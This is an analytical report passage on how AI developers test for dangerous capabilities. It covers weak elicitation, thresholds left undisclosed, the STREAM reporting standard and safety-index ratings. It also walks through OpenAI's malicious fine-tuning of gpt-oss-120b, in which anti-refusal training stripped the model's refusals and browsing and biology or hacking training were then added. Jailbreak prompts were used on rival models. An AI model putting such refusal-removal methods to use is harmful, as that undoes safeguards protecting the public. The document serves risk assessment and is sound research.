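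For example, Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks. The nonprofit METR had previously measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, compared with a difference of 0.03 between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for this.

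If the two scores measure the same thing, they show how large g can be, where g is the amount by which someone else beats the developer's own result. If Anthropic had set a danger threshold of 0.4 on these tasks, it would have cleared Sonnet 3.6 because its own score was 0.19 below the threshold, but METR's score would have exceeded the threshold without any fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability changed even more, rising from the about 0.15 it first reported to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman considered several attempts more realistic because people can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic still gave their models one attempt on such tasks.

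Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. This appears to be the CyberSecEval 2 case described earlier. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but tests this weak could not support Meta's argument that they ruled out dangerous capabilities.

Google DeepMind's example is about counting attempts, and the other two are about how the testers set up and ran the model. None concerns fine-tuning, but they matter to the upper-bound claim because a developer will usually test its fine-tuned copy with the same tools and scoring as its other models. A set-up that hides most of what an ordinary model can do may also hide the effect of fine-tuning.

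Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries (pass@10). A model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of passing by that standard if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic expected that such a model could "likely be easily improved" to succeed far more often, and fine-tuning is one obvious way to do that. An evaluator who cannot do a fine-tuning run can therefore use pass@10 as a rough guide to what training might achieve, although it will miss any skill that the model never shows without training.

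### Results without a threshold

Better elicitation makes a score more trustworthy, but readers also need to know what score would have counted as dangerous. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies mostly did not disclose this.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It described one as close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without explaining how these results fitted that conclusion or what results would have changed it. In cybersecurity, it said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's deep research model had solved 70% of those tasks, and the company did not say what score would be sufficient.

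Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help people past the main obstacles to making a weapon. It supported this claim with results from six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman found no comparison with human performance, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones its conclusions relied on. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd. The company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous biological capabilities, but not to the smaller Sonnet 4. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. For one group of three simulated computer networks, it reported only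 that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

Anthropic also changed how it used its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, it had said the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the models were below the threshold on this test, without mentioning its earlier judgement.

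Stein-Perlman thought that companies could easily publish their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds, but that better elicitation, and some way of holding companies accountable for it, would take more effort.

### What STREAM requires

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on dangerous-capability tests. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include researchers at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford University. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers use the standard voluntarily.

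STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the test to a threat | 3 |
| Construction, grading and scoring of the test | 9 |
| Elicitation | 3 |
| The model's performance | 3 |
| Human or other baselines for comparison | 5 |
| Interpretation of the results | 5 |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as the three that apply only when people grade the answers and the three that apply only when a model does. For each test, a report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it provides only a specified minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion that applies. They count only what is in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for describing its fine-tuning in a separate paper unless the system card repeats the description.

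Several criteria would help readers check an upper-bound claim. For full credit, a developer must give the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, justify them, and say when it chose them. It must identify the model version it tested and, if that was not the released version, estimate the difference in capability. It must confirm whether the published score is the highest it obtained under any conditions. It must also forecast how better elicitation might raise the model's performance over the next three to six months and, for an open-weight model, over 12 to 24 months as well. This forecast amounts to an estimate of how g will grow after release.

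### What a developer must say about fine-tuning

Criterion 3.iii covers elicitation methods. To reach the minimum, a developer must briefly describe how it prompted the model and sampled the answers, and say whether it provided tools or scaffolding. If it fine-tuned a model for the tests, it must say so. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the developer designed its prompts, what limits it set on time or output, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

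On fine-tuning, the standard contains two versions of the full-credit requirement. According to the main text, descriptions of fine-tuning "must describe the dataset used". The detailed checklist for graders is looser and accepts a brief description of "the dataset and/or methods". The requirements come to this:

| Fact about the fine-tuning run | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| That it took place | Required | Required |
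| The dataset | Not required | Required in the main text; in the checklist, a description of the methods is enough |
| Number of training examples | Not required | Not required |
| Training compute | Not required | Not required |
| Stopping rule | Not required | Not required |

The checklist never mentions the length or cost of training, so a developer could get full marks whether its training run had levelled off or was still improving. A strict grader might ask for more, because the main text also calls for a "high degree of detail" and for "resource ceilings", but its examples of ceilings are inference time and tokens, which limit the model only while it takes the test.

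McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text for each criterion. Their sample for 3.iii describes a team of six full-time researchers who worked for eight weeks, five answers to each question, and access to scientific databases, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning. A developer that followed it closely would reveal a lot about how hard it had tried with prompts and tools. In the sample for another criterion, the imaginary developer fine-tuned a model to grade answers automatically, using 2,847 question-and-answer pairs, none of them from the test. A similar sentence about the model being tested would show outsiders how much data the developer had used and whether it had trained on the test questions.

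The fine-tuning items apply only to developers that did some fine-tuning. A developer that did none doesn't have to say so, though it does have to say if it provided no tools or scaffolding. A reader who finds no mention of fine-tuning therefore cannot tell whether the developer did none or failed to report it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to tell when such conditional information is missing, and that its absence may not affect the score.

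The criterion would still improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. McCaslin and colleagues adopt Adler's point that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" alone is much less informative than a description of the type of data and the methods used. OpenAI had published a row of scores for a fine-tuned GPT-4o without explaining it. That would meet the minimum requirement on fine-tuning, because it disclosed that the model existed, but it would not earn full credit.

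### Letting a third party see the rest

STREAM lets a developer withhold hazardous details, such as the contents of a dataset about pathogens, without losing marks if it confirms in its report that it has shared them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The developer also includes that party's attestation in the report. McCaslin and colleagues flag several places where they expect this to be necessary. Developers can do the same elsewhere if they reasonably believe publishing would be against the public interest.

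An attestation about elicitation may have to do more than confirm that someone has seen the details. If a developer could show that its elicitation was rigorous only by revealing sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues want a third party to vouch for the rigour. For a fine-tuned model, this would come close to a methodology review, because the third party would have to judge whether the training examples were good enough and whether the developer had trained for long enough.

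The attestation route lets the developer decide what is too sensitive to publish. Developers can also withhold details for commercial reasons, because McCaslin and colleagues do not want to force companies to reveal proprietary methods. They do not specify how much time or access the third party should have. No criterion covers training compute or the stopping rule, so a developer could obtain an attestation for everything it had withheld without telling the third party about either. A later version of the standard could require developers to publish both.

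### Three system cards under the standard

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to grade the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards for being among the most detailed.

For most tests, two analysts independently went through each criterion element by element, noted the relevant text, table or figure, and gave a grade with a short written reason. All three authors then met to settle their differences, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. They had less time for the Gemini card, so only one analyst made the initial assessment, but all three discussed it in detail. They then sent their judgements to each company's safety team, which could point out passages they had missed,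 and considered any objections before making the grades final.

Each card included useful details that the others lacked. Some omissions would have been easy to fix. For example, a developer could have copied the number of questions in a benchmark, or human experts' scores on it, from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

All three cards also lacked example test questions, a full description of elicitation, and an explanation of what evidence would have led the developer to assign a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues point out that without the elicitation details, readers cannot tell whether a score is close to the model's true capability or would have been different with a more tailored approach. Their finding is not specific to fine-tuning, however, because a card can fall short on criterion 3.iii by omitting a prompt or a temperature setting. A developer would lose no marks for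 not fine-tuning its model.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may hold back elicitation details because these could help attackers or have commercial value. They recommend that a developer publish as much as it can and give the full details to an independent third party, which could check that the elicitation followed best practice and say so publicly.

The developers came closer to meeting the requirement to say what would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally, meaning results set in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not directly explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative set of results instead of a binding rule, as long as the developer published it before testing and explained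 any later revision. Publishing it in advance would make an upper-bound claim more credible, because a developer that keeps its threshold private can adjust it after seeing the score.

Overall, the graders felt that cards had become more detailed over time, but they warned that three cards from one spring may not represent the industry. They also accepted that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades or with the criteria.

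Reports of ordinary benchmarks often leave out details too. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of more than 130,000 reported scores, shows that 78% of results omit at least one detail of the set-up. The most common omissions are the limit on output length and the settings that control how the model chooses its words, both of which developers could report in a single line.

### What a good grade would leave open

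The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend it to cybersecurity, but they do not consider it sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI counted only closed questions with automatic grading as benchmarks, so STREAM may cover somewhat more than these shares suggest. Even so, a card could earn full marks while many of the developer's biology tests went ungraded.

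STREAM also measures the quality of the reporting rather than the quality of the tests. A developer that fine-tuned a model on a few dozen general biology questions and described them accurately would meet the dataset requirement, even though the run would provide almost no evidence of what a determined adversary could achieve. An informed reader could at least see this and discount the score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. In the RE-Bench case, better reporting might have explained why Anthropic's score was so far below METR's, but it would not have raised the score.

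### Ratings from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it rated the level of detail in their reports on dangerous-capability tests and counted the pages:

| Company and model | Detail on biology and chemistry | Detail on cybersecurity | Pages on severe risks | Total pages |
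|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | High | High | 36 | 122 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Moderate | 16 | 31.5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High | 8 | 17 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Minimal | Minimal | 1 | 14.5 |

It found no such tests in the reports of DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

A developer can rate highly in this table despite describing its elicitation poorly. The institute rated Anthropic's biology section highly, noting more than ten evaluations with quantitative results and comparisons with people and other models, but Reed and colleagues found that the same card did not describe its elicitation in full. The institute also rated Google DeepMind's reporting on AI research ability highly, where counting several attempts had raised the company's score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed about what a card contained. The institute credited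 Google DeepMind's biology section with human baselines, while Stein-Perlman found no comparison with human performance. They may have read different editions of the card.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recorded what companies had disclosed about how they tested newer models. The entries for Anthropic mention tools, scaffolding and helpful-only versions, and those for OpenAI mention tools and a maximum-verbosity setting. None mentions a copy of a model that a company had trained further in biology or hacking. The entries do show progress on the choice of checkpoint, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all ran their final safety tests on the version they released.

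The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies from A (best) to F (fail). For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received C+, the highest grade given. Meta got D+ and xAI D−, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for information sharing were higher, with B+ for Anthropic and B− for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and misalignment, a year after Stein-Perlman had criticised its elicitation on research tasks. The risk assessment grade combines six indicators, so it does not show whether or how a company fine-tuned its models for testing.

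## August 2025: how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous, and what it found

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The biology copy answered dangerous questions that the original refused, but was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking copy was barely better than the original. OpenAI concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field.

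### Two questions about an irreversible release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that anyone can modify an open-weight model and nobody can reverse its spread. The developer therefore has to estimate before release what others could modify the model to do.

OpenAI had accepted this principle before gpt-oss existed. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) quotes a comment the company had earlier submitted to the NTIA, a US government agency. OpenAI argued there that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework also gave released weights as its example of a case that calls for fine-tuning.

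OpenAI tested the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and found it below the "indicative thresholds" for High in all three of the framework's categories. That result did not rule out a modified version reaching High. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and had filtered some hazardous biology out of its pre-training data, but an attacker could train the refusals away and give the model a web browser. OpenAI therefore asked two further questions.

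One question was about absolute risk, whether an adversary could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The other was about marginal risk, whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The answers can differ, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already download may still be dangerous if the existing models are too, and the best open model in biology may be of little use to a terrorist. The upper-bound claim is only about absolute risk.

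OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, the framework's third category, because it saw no plausible chance that doing so would raise the model to the High level. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the experiments, explain that the model's ordinary training already included many software and research tasks, so they expected more such training to add little.

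OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialist data. Such an adversary could attack the model in many ways, but OpenAI concentrated on incremental reinforcement learning, which continues a finished model's training on new tasks. It considered this the most suitable method because its own training system could add skills this way without damaging the model's reasoning. OpenAI trained and tested the model at the model's highest reasoning setting.

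### Removing the refusals

Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b. In the model card, OpenAI says only that it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, and in one hacking comparison it calls the untuned model the "launch candidate". The difference between the near-final checkpoint and the launch candidate may be trivial, but late changes to o1-preview had raised its score on one set of hacking tasks by about 16 points. If the fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss came from an earlier version than the untuned model it was compared with, the comparison understates what the fine-tuning added.

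In the first stage, anti-refusal training, OpenAI gave the model unsafe requests and rewarded answers that complied. After OpenAI adjusted the settings, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held steady. The steady scores matter because crude training can damage a model, and a damaged model's scores on the danger tests would be falsely reassuring. OpenAI had used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other recent models.

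### Training in biology

OpenAI next trained the model to use a web browser. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching or opening pages, and reading the results. Earlier work had found that browsing considerably raises scores on biological risk tests.

OpenAI combined this with specialist biology tasks. Some came from public question sets, including the biology part of GPQA, the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge), LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench. Others came from experts; OpenAI had worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up in the lab and seldom write down.

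The last kind of training data was synthetic. OpenAI used its o3 model to insert errors into real laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI added this dataset after outside reviewers asked for training material closer to one of the tests, according to METR (2025), one of those reviewers.

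### The biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own:

- The tacit-knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of making a biological threat. Answering them may require hands-on experience or knowing people in the field.
- The long-form test asks for sensitive information about the same five stages. Another model grades the answers against a detailed rubric.
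- ProtocolQA, in OpenAI's version, has 108 questions. Each takes a published protocol with a serious error in it, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure.
- TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses protocols that scientists have carried out themselves and that are not available online. Its errors often concern physical technique, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample.

A model with a browser could look up some of the answers. OpenAI blocked certain websites during the protocol tests. For ProtocolQA, it also used a classifier to flag possible cheating, then checked the flagged cases by hand.

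The scores below, in per cent, show the effect of each stage of training.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| After anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| With browsing as well | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| With biology data as well | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, without refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
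| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | about 20 | 42 (median), 54 (see below) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The score on the long-form questions rose from 0% to 62.5%, by far the largest change. The original model could already answer many of these questions but had refused to. Browsing added about eight points on the tacit-knowledge test. The specialist biology data added 4.6 points on the long-form questions and less than three on each of the other tests.

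The fine-tuned copy scored below o3 on all four tests, though by little more than a point on two of them. It did far better than the experts on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, it outscored at least 80% of the experts but did not match the group's consensus answer. In a further test of virology troubleshooting, every model OpenAI tried exceeded the average human score of 40%.

The model scores clearly below the experts only on the two protocol tests. METR says it concentrated on ProtocolQA in its review for a similar reason. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's rating seemed likely to depend on that test. In the card, OpenAI bases its biology conclusion on "complex protocol debugging tasks", where the model did not meet the indicative thresholds. It adds that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work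 that depends on seeing things. An adversary could partly get around this by describing an image in words.

If 54% is the threshold on ProtocolQA, an adversary would have to beat OpenAI's fine-tuned copy by about 26 points to reach it. On TroubleshootingBench the gap is about 11 points. Each gap is roughly ten times what the biology data added to the score in OpenAI's own training. That is good evidence for the upper-bound claim if the data were good, especially since OpenAI had built some of them to resemble the protocol tests. If the data were poor, the small gain reflects the training more than the limits of the model.

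The ProtocolQA margin is more secure than the TroubleshootingBench margin. The models answered only 52 questions on TroubleshootingBench, one for each protocol, so by a standard calculation a score near 26% is uncertain by up to about 12 points in either direction, which is enough to account for the gap. This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the experts answered the same questions. But there were only 12 experts, so their 80th-percentile score depends on two or three people.

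In the model card, OpenAI calls the 54% figure the "consensus" expert baseline, while Wallace and colleagues call it the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert. A consensus score would come from pooling the experts' answers, whereas an 80th-percentile score is that of one strong scientist among the 19 who took the test. The paper's description is probably the correct one, because OpenAI used the 80th percentile as its indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. Either way, the fine-tuned model scored far below 54%, and about 14 points below the median scientist.

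### o3 as a yardstick

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model did worse, so OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High as well.

The comparison favours gpt-oss. The o3 in the table had a browser and no refusals, but OpenAI had not given it the extra biology training that gpt-oss received. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to help gpt-oss, so they were more confident that any model that still beat it was truly more capable.

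The comparison is weakest in its reliance on o3's rating, which was below High. OpenAI never explained how o3's strong biology results fitted that rating, as Stein-Perlman complained in June 2025. An outsider who doubted the rating would learn less from the finding that the fine-tuned gpt-oss came out just below o3. The fine-tuned model did nearly as well as o3 on the long-form questions and the tacit-knowledge test, and anyone could now download the original gpt-oss and train it.

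### Training in hacking

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on capture-the-flag challenges, rewarding it for finding the hidden flag. The challenges covered subjects including cryptography, web applications, digital forensics and the analysis of compiled programs. The model worked in a terminal with common hacking tools. It reasoned, issued a command, read the output and continued until it found the flag or gave up.

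The copy also had a browser, so it could have cheated by looking up the published solutions that exist for many of these challenges. The researchers had o3 search the web several times for sites with solutions or source code, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name, and they saw no cheating.

OpenAI judged the fine-tuned model on professional challenges because its training data included high-school and college ones. It ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, though within the margin of error, and three points lower than o3.

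The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must plan and link the steps of an attack. In one, it had to exploit a shopping website and then move between machines. In another, it had to exploit a badly written web server to get login details for a cloud service. No model completed any of the five without help.

The paper and the model card differ on whether any model succeeded with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies some success with them. The model card says no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints". Both report no unaided success, but success with hints would matter because it would show how close the model was to completing a scenario, and an adversary with some hacking knowledge could supply similar hints.

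A score of zero is also less informative than it looks. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test, and if that means 30 per scenario, the model's true success rate on any one scenario could still be nearly 10%. Since both the original and the trained copy scored zero, the cyber ranges could not show whether the training had helped.

### Other ways to raise the scores

Reinforcement learning might have been the wrong method, so Wallace and colleagues tried several others. In cybersecurity, none of them added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3.

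The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had an internal model that preceded o3 attempt the training challenges and kept its successful attempts as examples for gpt-oss to imitate. Because gpt-oss might copy the other model's style as well as its hacking, they also tried having gpt-oss rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. Neither version improved the results.

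OpenAI also had gpt-oss propose several commands at each step and pick the one it rated best. This "best-of-k" method brought only minor gains. In biology, OpenAI tried consensus, which takes the model's most common answer after it answers the same question many times. Generating more answers did not raise the score on the tacit-knowledge test.

Simply trying again was more promising, because a real attacker can repeat an attack until it works. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional hacking results:

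pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how much a new attempt differs from the previous ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each retry adds less. For example, if p were 10%, the model would need 14 independent attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success. If α were about 0.44, it would need about 367.

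Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They accept that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when working in private, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. The number of attempts needed would deter attackers on a live system, where hundreds of failed attacks would attract attention.

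The estimate is less reassuring than it first appears. In the caption to their graph, the researchers put a human professional at 50% and write that gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts to reach that level. By their own formula, it would need at most about 180, half the number needed to reach 75%, as long as later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The estimate also extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts as the data cover, if the curve rests on the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI mentions in the card.

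### Why biology improved and hacking hardly did

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither could help much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the hacking tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

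Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out any long task on a computer and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misjudged when a tool would time out, misread output, ignored hints, or abandoned a promising approach and guessed the flag. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long computer tasks, and the researchers were not surprised that some extra practice on hacking challenges made little difference.

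The explanation is plausible, but the weaknesses may still be easy to fix. METR had seen similar failures in o1-preview and o1 and considered many of them spurious or easy to repair. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic. Other researchers have improved performance by having one agent keep track of the plan and assign parts of the work to other agents. An attacker might therefore gain more by building a better scaffold, which requires no fine-tuning, than by collecting more hacking challenges.

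Reinforcement learning has a different limit in biology, where many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge. Rewarding a model for good answers does not teach it facts that were missing from its training data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary might gain more by continuing the pre-training, for example on the kinds of documents OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence that the filtering made little difference, because gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on more biological text. But the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the filtering directly by training a copy of gpt-oss on the missing documents.

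### Comparison with other open models

To answer the question of marginal risk, OpenAI ran the biology tests on three open-weight models from Chinese developers. It began with DeepSeek R1-0528 and added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
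| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned for biology | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

OpenAI did not fine-tune the three competitors or give them a browser. In the web version of the card, OpenAI says it used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to defeat a model's safety training, to get around the competitors' refusals on the long-form questions. The table therefore compares the best performance OpenAI could get from gpt-oss with something close to the others' ordinary performance.

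Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned competitors biases the results against gpt-oss. An adversary could have fine-tuned Qwen 3 or Kimi K2 as well, so the table understates what open models already offered and overstates what gpt-oss would add. The case for a small marginal risk is strong where an untuned competitor still equals the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Two of the three competitors scored higher than it on the long-form questions, and an untuned model came very close to matching it on the tacit-knowledge test.

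The results on the protocol tests are less clear. The fine-tuned gpt-oss led the best competitor by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, but the original model already had more than half of each lead. Leads of this size could be due to chance on tests this short, though they are in protocol debugging, the skill on which OpenAI's rating depended.

OpenAI's two documents differ in tone on whether gpt-oss advances the frontier of open models. In the card, the company poses this question and answers with a plain "no". Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" but does not substantially advance the frontier. Their wording fits the protocol results better.

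The marginal risk of gpt-oss also depended on when it was measured. When outside testers at SecureBio examined the fine-tuned model, R1-0528 was the strongest open competitor, and gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 then narrowed the gap before OpenAI released gpt-oss, so its marginal risk fell although the model itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues recognise the danger of relying on marginal risk, since a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could carry open models past a dangerous level without any one developer taking a large step. They therefore argue that developers should also consider absolute risk.

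### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examined the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack".

The card gives two accounts of how fully the tests drew out the model's capabilities. In the biology section, OpenAI describes "maximum elicitation conditions" designed to test the upper bound of those capabilities. In the cybersecurity section, it repeats the warning from its earlier system cards that the results are probably lower bounds. That warning is sensible for a routine test of a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. But the case for an open-weight release requires g, the amount by which an adversary might beat the developer's score, to be small, and the warning implies that g could be large.

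Wallace and colleagues say in the abstract of their August 2025 paper that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the 2026 version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they replaced this with the statement that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited".

They do not expect this conclusion to hold for long. If progress continues at a similar pace, they write, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. Developers who want to keep releasing weights would then need other protections, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and society would need stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

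## What the gpt-oss documents say about data, compute and stopping, and what they leave out

OpenAI's paper and model card for gpt-oss give outsiders only part of what they need to judge how hard the company tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published the number of training challenges for the hacking run and a method for deciding when to stop it. The text of the two documents contains neither for the biology run, although gpt-oss showed the most capability in biology. OpenAI did not report how much computing power either run used, only the budget of the adversary it had in mind.

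The table covers the text of the 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues, including its appendices, and of the model card from OpenAI.

| | Hacking run | Biology run |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training data | Described | Named |
| Amount of data | 264 challenges | Not given |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Professional challenges kept for the final test | No check described |
| Starting model | Near-final checkpoint | Near-final checkpoint |
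| Compute used | Not given | Not given |
| Number of runs tried | Not given | Not given |
| Stopping rule | Early stopping on a separate benchmark | Not given |

### Data

Wallace and colleagues took their hacking challenges from public competitions such as CSAW and GoogleCTF. They trained the model on 264 challenges, which were the high-school and college ones and some they had not sorted by difficulty, and kept the professional ones for the final test. An appendix breaks the 264 down by subject. An outsider can therefore see how much training material the model had and how it related to the test.

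This was a small amount of training data. Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 problems to train models in mathematics. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a hacking challenge is a long exercise that a model can attempt many times, but a model gets no practice in a technique that none of its challenges requires. Wallace and colleagues call their data "relatively small-scale" and say it covers cryptography well but includes no real-world zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the program's maker. They also tried supervised training on another model's successful attempts at some of these challenges, but they don't say how many successful attempts they had.

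For biology, the documents name the data sources but don't give their sizes. Four of the sources are public question sets, though OpenAI used only part of some, such as the Cloning Scenarios in LAB-Bench. Anyone can count the questions in these sets to get a rough upper limit on the public material, but the count doesn't show whether OpenAI used every question or how often the model saw each one.

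The internal sources are harder to assess. They include a dataset on tacit knowledge that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, multiple-choice questions about organic chemistry, and a "bio translation" dataset that the paper does not explain. The training mix also contained the anti-refusal data and the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used for deep research. Readers cannot tell what share of the training was about biology. METR and the other outside reviewers received a detailed description of the mix in confidence.

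The most important missing number is the size of the synthetic set of flawed protocols, because the risk rating depended heavily on protocol debugging. All the specialist biology data together raised the ProtocolQA score by only 2.6 points. Such a small gain after training on 100,000 flawed protocols would suggest that the model could not learn much more this way, but if the set contained only 200, an adversary could easily collect more and might do much better.

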